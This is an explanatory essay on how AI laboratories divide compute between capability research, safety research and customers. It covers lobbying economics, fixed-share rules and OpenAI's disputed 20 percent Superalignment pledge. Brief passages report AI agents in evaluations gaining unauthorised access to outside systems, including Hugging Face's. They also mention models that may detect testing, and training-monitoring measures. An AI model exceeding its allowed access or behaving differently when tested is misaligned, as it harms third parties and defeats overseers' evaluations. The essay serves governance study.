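# Fixed Rules for Allocating Compute and Safety Budgets Inside AI Organisations

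## Shared compute, safety budgets and who divides them

A frontier laboratory, meaning a company that develops the most capable AI models, has one stock of computing power. Its leaders have to divide that stock among research on stronger models, research on making models safe, and the service that customers pay for. They mostly do this case by case, but they can settle some cases in advance with an allocation rule, which is a formula or fixed share that determines how much of a shared resource each unit receives. A simple example is "Safety research gets at least 10 percent of our chips." Such a rule is attractive for safety research because safety teams bring in little or no revenue and compete for chips with colleagues who bring in more. However, those colleagues can then try to turn the rule's wording and numbers to their advantage.

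### What compute is, and why it runs short

The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* defines compute as the specialised chips, data centres and power needed to train AI models and run them for customers. Compute is the largest expense of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026.

Chips differ widely in speed, so a plain count of them means little. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, converts each laboratory's capacity into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. By that measure, OpenAI could use about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind about 1.6 million and Anthropic about 1.2 million. These estimates are very uncertain, and DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from around 1 million to 2.5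 million. Inside a company, a more convenient unit is the GPU-hour, which is one chip (a GPU, or graphics processing unit) running for one hour.

A laboratory that runs short of compute cannot quickly get more. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest, often on contracts that run for years. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic commits to capacity well before it needs it, and that the short-term compute it adds when demand exceeds that capacity typically costs more per unit. The hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract has risen 60 percent in a year, according to a figure from the data firm SemiAnalysis cited in the Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*. Because the total is close to fixed over a single quarter, extra compute for one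 team must mostly come from another.

### Three uses for the same chips

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, sorts the pool into three uses. Capability research trains stronger models and tests better methods. Safety research makes those models less likely to cause harm. Serving customers is what engineers call inference: finished models answer questions, write code and do other paid work. If x, s and i are the shares of capability research, safety research and customers, then

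x + s + i = 1,

which only says that every unit of compute goes to exactly one use. More for safety means less for one of the other two, and the two sources cost different things. Taking compute from customers costs them service now and delays no model. Taking it from capability research spares today's customers but pushes back every later model, along with the better service those models would have brought.

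Compute can move between the three uses because much of the hardware suits all of them. Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" in a passage that Gan quotes, though it also warns that it may end up with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs. In March 2025, an OpenAI image-generation launch drew more users than the company's chips could serve, so it moved "a bunch of compute from research" to meet the demand, according to its president, Greg Brockman. Gizmodo quotes him calling this "sacrificing the future for the present". Safety research at Anthropic also competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers, according to the account of the company's draft prospectus in The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

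### Who decides

Senior executives make the largest decisions about compute. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent Alphabet, has said that when company leaders allocate compute, they focus on making sure that Google DeepMind has what it needs to build cutting-edge models. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit* (2026) reports his remark and describes Google's search and cloud units competing for the same chips. In *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman told taekim that OpenAI's most intense internal conversations are about compute allocation. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI reassessed its regular compute budget every quarter. Fortune's sources said that a safety team that had been publicly promised 20 percent received far less. Anthropic does not disclose how it decides to divide its compute.

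The Los Angeles Times found that access to compute at DeepMind influences which projects researchers pursue, how fast they work and which leaders they align themselves with. Andrew Dai, a researcher there who wanted to improve how AI models understand images, left after concluding that he could not get the chips inside Google. Google paid $2.7 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer in 2024. Less than two years later, he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute allocation in favour of another project. He left for OpenAI shortly afterwards.

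These stories over-represent people who lost an argument and left, and Google describes its process as rigorous and ongoing. They are decent evidence that people compete for chips and shape their careers around that competition, but poor evidence that Google divided the chips badly.

Software can take over part of the daily work of allocating compute. Ai2's *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters* describes a scheduler that the research institute uses to divide a training cluster by time budgets and fair shares. This allocation rule only governs access to a cluster, which is a much smaller matter than how much an organisation should devote to safety.

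### How the laboratories split their compute

Outsiders have to piece the split together from company disclosures, press reports and financial accounts.

| Laboratory and period | Research and development | Customers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about three quarters | the remainder | Gan |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, 2025 | at least 62%, including internal use and free users | at most 38%, paying customers only | Gan |
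| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least 73%, including internal use and free users | at most 27%, paying customers only | Gan |

The rows are not directly comparable, because Anthropic's give bounds on dollars spent rather than chip-hours. Still, OpenAI's research share fell by about 25 percentage points in a year, while the upper bound on the share Anthropic spent serving paying customers fell by 11. A fixed share would have had to hold despite changes of that size.

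Google DeepMind's compute use is harder to estimate, because it shares its parent company's chips with outside customers and services such as Search. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a best guess of slightly under half of Google's total.

None of these figures separates safety research from capability research. Anthropic has published an estimate for a single week, but no laboratory in the table has a regular, audited series. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they use their compute, for example by separating AI research, safety research and outside customers, and that third-party auditors check the reports.

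### An imaginary laboratory

The worked examples use an imaginary laboratory with 100 units of compute, of which 50 go to capability research, 5 to safety research and 45 to customers. A compute committee of executives and research leads meets every quarter to divide them. This split is the reference case in Gan's model and is an assumption, not an estimate for any real company. It is close to OpenAI's even division in 2025 and gives customers a larger share than Anthropic does.

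Suppose the committee wants to double safety research's compute from 5 units to 10. Gan assumes that the pace of capability research rises with the square root of its compute, and that the value of customer service rises with its own compute in the same way. If the 5 units come from capability research, it drops from 50 units to 45 and its pace falls by about 5 percent (the square root of 45/50 is 0.95). If they come from customer service, it drops from 45 units to 40 and its value falls by about 6 percent. Safety research gains only about a fifth more knowledge per month from twice the compute, because half of its learning in the model needs no dedicated compute and the other half also follows a square root. The exponents are guesses, and different ones would change these results, but the example suggests that the committee's quarterly dispute is over a few percent of one group's output.

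Five more terms recur, each with an example from this laboratory.

- *Discretion* is leaders' freedom to decide the division case by case. The committee gives customers 3 extra units because a product launch went better than expected.
- *Pre-commitment* means binding oneself now to a later choice, so that departing from it is impossible or costly. The laboratory signs a contract that hands 10 units a quarter to an outside safety institute and owes a penalty if it takes them back.
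- The *base* is the total to which a percentage applies. Safety's 5 units are 5 percent of all compute but 9 percent of research compute.
- An *indicator* is a measured quantity that a formula uses to set a share. Safety research receives one extra unit for every serious incident in the previous quarter.
- *Gaming* means changing an indicator without changing what it is meant to measure. Staff file a serious incident as a minor one, so the count falls and the danger stays where it was.

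### Where manipulation enters

If the laboratory adopts a rule that gives safety research 10 percent of compute, people who want those chips for themselves can try to influence the decision, the total from which the 10 percent is calculated, what counts as safety research, or any indicators in the formula.

When there is no rule, units try to influence the allocation decision. They lobby the committee, inflate their forecasts and time their requests for when a rival project looks weak. These influence activities (effort that units spend on swaying the people who allocate, instead of on their work) take up time even when they fail. A rule reduces the opportunities for this but doesn't eliminate them, because units can still lobby the people who write the rule, and they know when it will be revised.

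The size of the safety budget also depends on which compute the percentage applies to. Ten percent of all compute is 10 units. If "compute" means only research compute, the base is 55 and safety gets 5.5, barely more than it had. If the laboratory leaves out 20 units that cloud companies run on its behalf, the base is 80 and safety gets 8. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) treats it as debatable whether a laboratory's compute includes the chips on which cloud partners sell its models, and the choice may shift the estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic by around 10 to 25 percent. Leaving those chips out can be justified, since the laboratory may be unable to move them to research, but it also suits anyone who wants a smaller base.

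The laboratory can reach the 10 units by relabelling existing or unrelated work as part of the protected share. For example, it could add the word "safety" to the project titles of 5 units of capability work without any researcher doing anything new. How work is classified also affects the figures when nobody is cheating. Anthropic spent at most 27 percent of its compute bill on paying customers in the first half of 2026, but Tom's Hardware puts the cost of free access to Claude at up to another $640 million. Counting free users as customers raises the share to up to 34 percent, although the compute is used in the same way.

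A split between safety and capability research is harder to enforce than one between research and serving customers. Gan notes that cloud providers can see whether a job is training or inference, but that this isn't enough to tell the two kinds of research apart. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every workload and then sort the log by purpose. They argue that the basic version of their method would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown and needs stronger auditing.

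When a formula ties budgets to measurements, staff can gain by distorting those measurements. Suppose safety research receives 5 units of compute plus one for every 4 percentage points of failures on a safety test. A failure rate of 20 percent then yields 10 units. Capability staff could train the next model on the test questions, bringing the rate down to 8 percent and freeing 3 units without making the model safer outside the test. Safety staff have an incentive to make the test harder, because more failures would bring them more compute. Results may also be unreliable if a model can tell that it is being tested. Anthropic's draft prospectus calls this possibility a "significant limitation" on assessing a model's safety, according to The Indian Express.

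Gan's model assumes that compute uses are observable, allocations are enforceable and the laboratory has no private objective. These assumptions are reasonable for working out an ideal division, but in a real laboratory they are in dispute.

Taking the decision out of leaders' hands may reduce manipulation, or it may only shift it to the base, the classification and the indicators. For example, a rule might stop lobbying that used to take 3 units a quarter from safety research. If relabelling then takes 3 units from real safety work while the accounts still show 10, the loss is just as large and harder to see. The rule is an improvement if relabelling takes only 1 unit, or if an auditor can detect it where nobody could have detected private lobbying. The effect probably differs from rule to rule. A fixed share has no indicator to manipulate, though it still needs a base and a definition of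 safety work. A formula based on test results can adjust when the danger changes, but people can also manipulate the results.

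## How much to leave to managers' judgment

An allocation rule can reduce lobbying, but it also limits a compute committee's freedom to give chips to whichever project looks best this quarter. The rule's value depends on the size of each effect.

Economists have studied this trade-off in ordinary companies, where headquarters collects the money that divisions earn and redistributes it. They call this an internal capital market, because headquarters allocates money to divisions much as banks and investors do to independent firms. Most of the evidence is about cash and factories, so it applies only partly to chips.

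### Why leaders can't just ignore lobbying

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts set out a theory of influence activities in a chapter of *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy* (1990), edited by Alt and Shepsle. They distinguish three ways these activities harm an organisation, even when its leaders are honest and intelligent. Staff spend time and ingenuity trying to sway decisions. Leaders make worse decisions because the people who inform them have distorted or withheld facts. The organisation's defences against lobbying also do harm. For example, if the committee stops team leads from pitching to it directly, it loses useful information.

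One problem with ignoring everyone who lobbies, according to Milgrom and Roberts, is that leaders need information that only interested people have. The head of a safety team knows best what an experiment could show, but also gains if the committee funds it. The US Congress has the same difficulty with military budgets, because it can't separate concern for national security from rivalry between the services and individuals' career ambitions.

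Teams also won't believe a promise to ignore lobbying. Suppose the committee announces in January that it will hear no requests until April. In February a team brings a striking result, and giving it 5 more units of compute would now help the whole laboratory. The committee will want to say yes, and every team can foresee this, so they all spend January preparing striking results. The committee can only prevent this by giving up its power to grant early requests, which rules out good interventions as well as bad ones.

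Some organisations accept that loss. Milgrom and Roberts describe universities that make each school responsible for its own income and spending and use a formula for payments to or from the centre. Professors can still complain that another school is richer, but they gain less by complaining because the centre can't easily move the money. Powell's *An Influence-cost Model of Organizational Practices and Firm Boundaries* builds on Milgrom and Roberts's 1988 argument that rigid practices which look inefficient can be the best response to influence activities, meaning employees' efforts to sway decisions in their own favour. By that argument, a budget rule can be worth keeping even if it occasionally allocates resources badly.

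Lobbying probably gets worse when people fear for their jobs. *Organizational Prospects, Influence Costs, and Ownership Changes* (Meyer, Milgrom and Roberts, 1992) presents a theoretical model in which the prospect of decline and layoffs creates extra influence costs in organisations with several units. Even if an AI laboratory's total compute is growing quickly, a team whose research direction is going out of favour still has a lot to lose.

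Lobbying can also change who gets the money. *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets* (Scharfstein and Stein, 2000) models division managers who engage in rent-seeking, working to enlarge their own share instead of the firm's profit. This gives them more bargaining power with the chief executive, who answers to outside investors and may placate them with bigger budgets instead of higher salaries. Stronger divisions end up subsidising weaker ones, which Scharfstein and Stein call a kind of "socialism". Rajan, Servaes and Zingales (2000) found that diverse firms, which are more prone to power struggles, give more resources to units with few investment opportunities.

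It isn't obvious what this implies for safety research. The problem in these papers is money going to projects that are worth little to the firm, and a project can be worth a lot without bringing in revenue. A safety team earns almost nothing, so in the firm's accounts it looks like a weak division subsidised by the others.

### What leaders can do that a rule can't

Stein (1997), in *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources*, argues in favour of letting headquarters allocate money between divisions. Unlike a bank that lends to a single division, headquarters can take money from one division and give it to another with better projects, which economists call winner-picking.

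Suppose an average unit of compute produces research worth 1. Two projects hold 15 units each, and after a month it becomes clear that one yields 2 per unit and the other 0.5. If nobody intervenes, they produce 37.5 in total. The committee could raise that to 60 by moving all the compute to the better project, provided returns there don't diminish.

Stein's model implies that internal capital markets may work better in companies with a relatively focused strategy. This is a point in favour of discretion in AI laboratories, because research leads can compare two training projects far more easily than a conglomerate's board can compare a chemical plant with a hotel chain. Comparing a training project with a safety project is harder, because the two have no common measure of success.

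Leaders can also respond to events that nobody considered when writing the rule. Milgrom and Roberts, following the economist Oliver Williamson, explain why nobody can write a complete contract, and their reasons apply equally to allocation rules. People can't foresee everything, and responding to an event often takes less work than planning for every possible one. Language is ambiguous, and the parties can only enforce a contract on facts that they share and a court can verify. This last limit matters a lot for safety, because much of what researchers know about a model's dangers is a judgment about odd behaviour, and it may be months before anyone can turn that judgment into a number that a formula could use.

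### What lobbying for 30 units costs

Suppose the imaginary laboratory fixes the use of 70 of its 100 units of compute and leaves 30 to the committee. Two teams want them, and each receives a share of the 30 equal to its share of the total lobbying effort. Effort is measured in the same units: spending 1 on lobbying means giving up work worth as much as 1 unit of compute. If Team A spends *a* and Team B spends *b*, Team A's net gain is

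30 × a/(a + b) − a.

Team A will increase its effort until one more unit of effort brings in exactly one more unit of compute. Differentiating with respect to *a*, that happens when

30 × b/(a + b)² = 1.

The teams are alike, so *a* equals *b*, and the condition becomes 30/(4*a*) = 1. Each team therefore spends 7.5, and together they spend 15.

Neither team can do better by changing its effort alone. Team A now nets 7.5 units. If it cuts its effort to 5 while Team B stays at 7.5, it receives 12 and nets 7. If it instead raises its effort to 10, it receives about 17.1 and nets about 7.1. Each team would net 15 if both stopped lobbying, but then either could take almost everything with a small effort.

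Each team ends up with 15 units of compute, which an even fixed split would have given it without any lobbying. Discretion is therefore worthwhile only if the committee's better information increases what the 30 units yield by more than 15. In the example of the two projects, moving 15 units gained 22.5, so discretion was better. If the projects had yielded 1.5 and 0.75 per unit, the gain would have been 11.25 and the fixed split would have been better. This comparison still overstates the case for discretion, because it assumes that the lobbying doesn't mislead the committee, yet the teams lobby as hard as before.

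The total of 15 is sensitive to the set-up.

| Change to the example | Total lobbying effort |
|---|---|
| None | 15 |
| Three equal teams compete for the 30 units | 20 |
| The committee controls only 10 units | 5 |
| Shares follow the square root of effort, so lobbying works less well | 7.5 |
| One team has half as much at stake as the other | 10 |

Some lobbying is also useful. If a third of the effort in the original example goes into pilot experiments that the laboratory would have wanted anyway, the waste falls from 15 to 10.

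The last row of the table is the most worrying for safety research. Suppose a capability team values the 30 units at 30, while a safety team's managers value them at only 15 because their pay and promotions depend less on the size of their experiments. The capability team then spends about 6.7 and the safety team about 3.3, so the capability team gets 20 units and the safety team gets 10. Those shares depend on what the managers personally stand to gain, not on the value of the research to the laboratory.

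Lobbying over a fixed rule can use up just as much as lobbying every quarter. If the laboratory fixes the division of the 30 units for eight quarters, the teams do all their lobbying at the start and compete for 240 units instead of 30. By the same arithmetic, they use up 120 units, which is still 15 per quarter.

The saving appears only if teams fight less hard over the rule than they would over eight separate decisions. They might, because managers who expect to leave within a year care about only four of the eight quarters. In that case the total falls to 60, or 7.5 per quarter. Teams may also not know yet which split will suit them in two years. Rule-writers who want less lobbying should therefore settle the rule before anyone knows who will gain from it.

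### Evidence from inside companies

The most detailed evidence comes from *Opening the Black Box* (Glaser, Lopez-de-Silanes and Sautner, 2010), which uses the internal accounts of a multinational conglomerate with more than 100,000 employees and follows its 20 business units from 2002 to 2006. Headquarters set annual budgets through a long process with a fixed calendar, standard forms and several rounds of negotiation. During the year, it approved large individual investments more quickly and less formally.

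In six quarters, headquarters also sold shares in other companies, which raised €938 million per quarter on average. The units had not planned for the money and had no say in the sales, so Glaser and colleagues could see what happened when a large sum arrived outside the normal process. They compared the outcomes with several measures of how powerful each of the 43 unit heads was. One measure combined years at the firm, years in powerful jobs and time spent working alongside future board members. Another counted things a manager had in common with the chief executive, such as a native language or a university. They also used a survey about lunches with superiors and visits to headquarters.

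Power had no detectable effect on the planned budgets, which went to units with better growth and profits, but it had a large effect on the windfalls. After an average windfall, a unit whose head ranked at the 25th percentile on the career measure raised its investment by 2 percent of the usual quarterly rate, compared with 39 percent for a unit whose head ranked at the 75th percentile. Greater skill does not seem to explain the difference, because according to the 2013 version of *Opening the black box*, the powerful managers overinvested, and their units later had lower performance and productivity.

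Managers also manipulated the formal budget process. Units invested less than they had budgeted 83 percent of the time, which Glaser and colleagues interpret as deliberate padding. A padded budget let a manager spend more when a windfall arrived, usually without going over budget. The process seems to have stopped powerful managers from getting larger budgets, but powerful and weak managers alike still padded theirs.

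This evidence comes from one company, and some of the measures of power are shaky. Glaser and colleagues ran their survey in 2008, after the period they studied, and only 20 of the 43 managers replied. Managers who were still at the firm were about three times as likely to respond as those who had left. The measures based on career records don't have this problem, and they show the same pattern.

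A more important limitation is that executives still negotiated and decided the annual budget instead of using a formula. The study therefore compares careful, scheduled judgment with quick judgment, and suggests that a laboratory could avoid much of the favouritism without adopting a fixed share.

Research spending at the conglomerate didn't respond to windfalls or to managers' power. Glaser and colleagues explain this partly by the fact that research budgets mostly pay scientists, who are hard to hire at short notice. The finding probably isn't reassuring for a research laboratory, which can give spare GPU-hours to another team on the same day. Compute freed by a cancelled training run looks more like the conglomerate's windfalls than like its research budget.

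Duchin and Sosyura (2013), in *Divisional Managers and Internal Capital Markets*, collected data by hand on divisional managers at large American companies in the S&P 500 index. Managers with social connections to the chief executive received more capital, and these connections mattered more than seniority or a seat on the board. This is consistent with the Los Angeles Times' account of DeepMind, where access to compute influences which leaders researchers align themselves with.

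A chief executive may give friends more capital because she knows when they exaggerate and so can trust their forecasts. In that case the connection improves her decision, so the extra capital isn't proof of favouritism. Either way, managers without connections have a harder time getting resources, and the head of a new safety team may well be one of them.

### The discount on diversified firms

Economists have also used share prices to try to measure how well headquarters allocates money. They estimate what each division of a conglomerate would be worth as an independent company, using the typical ratio of market value to sales among specialised firms in its industry. They then compare the sum of these estimates with the conglomerate's actual value. The conglomerate that Glaser and colleagues studied was worth about 15 percent less than the sum of its parts. They cite earlier work by Berger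 and Ofek, which found a similar average discount of 13 to 15 percent for American conglomerates.

The diversification discount would be strong evidence against discretion if it came from bad allocation, but it may instead reflect differences between the companies that choose to diversify and those that don't. A firm with a fading main business might be valued at 85 when a typical firm of its size is worth 100. If it buys a healthy company in another industry to escape the decline, the combined firm will trade at a discount even if headquarters divides every dollar perfectly. Campa and Kedia's *Explaining the Diversification Discount* is a standard reference for this selection argument. Separating selection from misallocation requires knowing what the same firms would have been worth if they had never diversified, which nobody can observe directly.

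Managers' incentives could also explain the discount, without selection or bad allocation. Brusco and Panunzi, in *Reallocation of Corporate Resources and Managerial Incentives in Internal Capital Markets*, assume that headquarters always moves money to the best use. Managers enjoy controlling funds, so a manager who expects headquarters to take the money away has less reason to work hard. The loss of effort can outweigh the gain from moving the money. *What do internal capital markets do?* also explains the discount through managers' incentives while assuming that headquarters redistributes resources efficiently.

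The discount is therefore weak evidence that leaders allocate badly. The incentive argument still gives a reason to limit discretion, even when leaders are fair and well informed. A team that spends six months making its code run on half the chips would like to keep the other half. If the committee gives those chips to a more promising project, the next team will have little reason to make the same effort.

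### What OpenAI and Anthropic moved in 2026

OpenAI's response to a security breach in July 2026 is the best recent argument for flexibility. OpenAI agents running a cybersecurity evaluation had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response. The company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer, restarting it on 28 August according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). When it moved work to more secure computing environments, it gave priority to safety and alignment research.

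OpenAI also expanded its automated monitoring of what models do during training and testing. It estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference being monitored. In the imaginary laboratory, monitoring 40 units of inference would take about 8 units, more than the 5 that the laboratory gives to all its safety research.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the journalist Alex Heath that the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and the new monitoring systems. In the remark, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, he doesn't give an amount or name the teams that lost compute. The August post doesn't mention a transfer or give a share for safety. Some of the chips may have come from the paused training, in which case the transfer took less away from other work than it would have in a normal month.

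Anthropic had incidents too, and reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three cases during evaluations. But its largest reported reassignment came before these disclosures and involved people, not compute. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic began a company-wide security effort in early April because it had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. After the July incidents, Anthropic also paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments.

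No published formula is known to have required any of these moves. A rule guaranteeing safety research 10 percent of compute wouldn't have moved any product engineers, and a laboratory could have complied with it while leaving many of its agents unmonitored. Leaders who could override the plan responded within weeks.

The same leaders had also made the earlier choices. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI hadn't applied its monitoring to all training and inference runs that used tools. Anthropic's April effort shows that leaders can act on a danger in advance, but the company says the effort missed evaluations, where its own incidents happened. Schaefer's (1998) *Influence Costs, Structural Inertia, and Organizational Change* offers one possible explanation for why firms often need a crisis before they change. In his model, influence activity creates barriers to change, and these are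 higher when the firm is doing well. OpenAI's response fits that model, but the company may simply have learned something new and acted on it. Both companies are describing their own conduct, so an outsider can't tell how many resources they moved or whether they moved them soon enough.

Anthropic's use of strict exit criteria in its reassignment is worth copying. Each team had to meet its criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. Leaders used their judgment to start the emergency but relied on criteria set in advance to end it. Without those criteria, every manager who had lost engineers would have had a reason from the first day to lobby for their return.

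### How large a reserve to keep

Milgrom (1988) argues in *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design* that an efficient organisation limits discretion especially over decisions that have large effects on who gets what but otherwise matter little to the organisation. For example, when two capability teams quarrel over 3 units of compute, the outcome can decide whether a project lead has a good year, but the laboratory as a whole gains almost the same either way. A fixed split is better here even if it is slightly wrong. The response to a model that has broken out of its test environment is the opposite case, because a bad decision could harm the whole organisation and people outside it.

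This suggests fixing most of the division and keeping a reserve that leaders can redirect in response to new information. In the lobbying example, cutting the reserve from 30 units to 10 cuts the wasted effort from 15 to 5. Waste per unit stays at one half, so a smaller reserve is better only if the first few units that leaders redirect are worth more than the last few. That seems likely, since leaders would normally deal with the most urgent problem first.

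The reserve also needs a procedure, or the best-connected managers will get most of it. Glaser and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance how to handle windfalls, and suggest that rotating managers between divisions would weaken their incentive to fight for any one division. A laboratory could split unexpected compute in the same proportions as its planned budget unless the committee records a reason to do otherwise. If 10 extra units arrived, capability research would get 5, customers 4.5 and safety research 0.5.

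That default would do little for safety research if its planned share were already too small, and leaders under commercial pressure may be tempted to keep it small. But a laboratory that had reserved 10 units for emergencies could have used 8 of them for the monitoring in the earlier example without taking compute from any team.

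## Stating what is divided, and over what period

A laboratory that fixes part of its resource allocation in advance has to put the rule into words. "Safety research gets 20 percent of our compute" leaves open which compute is counted, in what unit, over what period and who receives it. OpenAI made a promise of this kind in 2023, and people still disagree about how much compute it committed to.

### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

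On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team had four years to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem.

The announcement is ambiguous about who would receive this compute. OpenAI first introduces the team and dedicates the compute to "this effort", but later calls the team its "chief basic research bet" and says it expects many teams to contribute. It also describes the team's work as additional to the company's existing work on the safety of products like ChatGPT.

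People soon dropped or blurred the words "secured to date". Leike wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023). The South China Morning Post described the promise as 20 percent of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which a reader could take to include all the compute the company would acquire by 2027.

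The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 members left. Holmes's *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* reports that the company said it had moved them to its broader research arm. Leike wrote publicly that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute.

Most of what outsiders know about the refusals comes from unnamed sources, half a dozen of whom spoke to Kahn (2024) for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, in Fortune. They said OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, even though the team's total never came close to 20 percent. Researchers could also ask for "flex" compute between the quarterly budget meetings, but the sources said managers routinely rejected the team's requests for it. Five sources said the shortage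 got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, while another said it had existed from the beginning. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment.

In July 2024, five US senators asked OpenAI about its safety commitments in a letter published by Senator Brian Schatz's office as *Letter to OpenAI*. When they asked about the 20 percent promise, they left out the words "secured to date". Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that the company would keep its promise over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). He added that the promise "was always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company". Altman posted a similar statement the next day, reproduced in NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024).

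| Statement | Share of what | Period | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, July 2023 | compute secured to date | four years | superintelligence alignment, chiefly the new team |
| Kwon's letter, July 2024 | compute that OpenAI "had secured" | several years | safety work across the company |
| Altman's post, August 2024 | "the computing resources" | none given | safety work across the company |

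The original announcement partly supports OpenAI's position, because it said OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. But it also distinguished the new effort from existing product safety work. If OpenAI now counts that product work towards the 20 percent, it has made the promise easier to keep. Neither Kwon's nor Altman's statement about the promise said how much compute OpenAI had delivered so far.

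In an April 2026 New Yorker article quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz write that four people who worked on or closely with the team put its actual resources at 1 to 2 percent of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said that most of this was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping better hardware for profitable work, which OpenAI disputes. Leike reportedly complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, who told him the commitment had never been realistic. Speaking on the record, Leike called the pledge "a pretty effective retention tool".

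Testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI adds little about the share. Piedmont Exedra reported that Rosie Campbell, who left OpenAI when it dissolved its AGI Readiness team, testified about the loss of safety teams and acknowledged that commercial AI products need computing power. It also reported that she learned at the end of 2024 that Superalignment would be disbanded too, which conflicts with the reports from May of that year. The judge accepted the jury's verdict for OpenAI and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. That outcome doesn't establish whether OpenAI kept its pledge.

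The public record shows that OpenAI changed its wording and dissolved the team, and that a team leader complained about compute. The 1 to 2 percent figure is less certain. Fortune and The New Yorker published consistent accounts two years apart, but they may have spoken to some of the same people.

### What 20 percent over four years can mean

One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

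These readings differ even more if the laboratory is growing. Suppose the imaginary laboratory starts with a fleet of 100 units and triples it every year, to 300, 900 and 2,700. The table shows how many units safety research would get each year, with its share of that year's fleet in brackets. The last column gives the four-year total in unit-years, where one unit-year is one unit running for a year.

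| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Unit-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units throughout | 20 (20%) | 20 (6.7%) | 20 (2.2%) | 20 (0.7%) | 80 |
| 5 units a year | 5 (5%) | 5 (1.7%) | 5 (0.6%) | 5 (0.2%) | 20 |
| Most of it in the last year | 1 (1%) | 1 (0.3%) | 1 (0.1%) | 17 (0.6%) | 20 |
| 20 percent of the current fleet | 20 (20%) | 60 (20%) | 180 (20%) | 540 (20%) | 800 |

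Safety research gets 40 times as much under the most generous reading as under the least generous. The words "secured to date" rule out only the reading in the last row.

Growth also gives leaders a reason to delay. Handing over 17 units in the first year would take 17 percent of the fleet, but waiting until the fourth year would take only 0.6 percent. Leaders can therefore postpone nearly everything and still keep their promise while giving up little of the fleet. In Gan's model, when customers give up the compute, safety research should instead get relatively more early on, because knowledge gained early protects against more of the danger still to come.

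The choice of reading also affects how badly OpenAI did. If its fleet had doubled to 200 units by the time the team was getting 1 to 2 percent, the team would have had 2 to 4 units. That is far below 20 and slightly below 5, but more than the single unit required under the third reading. Even if the unnamed sources are right, OpenAI could argue that nothing is overdue until July 2027, so the promise gave the team very little to rely on.

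Tripling in a year is plausible. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. If the company had fixed its safety budget at $466 million per half-year, or 20 percent of the earlier figure, that budget would have equalled 5.2 percent of its compute spending a year later. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months, so a constant 5 percent share amounts to twice as much compute after half a year.

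A safety budget set as a share of the current fleet grows with the fleet, but it may grow faster than the number of researchers who can use it. Superalignment's 25 people would have struggled to find good experiments for 540 units. Still, a drafter who wants safety research to keep its relative weight should apply the percentage to the current fleet and check it every quarter, because a 10 percent share averaged over a year could be met by allocating nothing for three quarters and 40 percent in the last.

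### Total compute or research compute

Ten percent of the imaginary laboratory's research compute is just over half as much as 10 percent of its total compute. The research base is also easier to shrink. Suppose 20 units of research compute are used to adapt a model for paying customers. If managers reclassify this work as "customer service", the research base falls from 55 units to 35 and safety's share falls from 5.5 units to 3.5, even though the chips do the same work as before.

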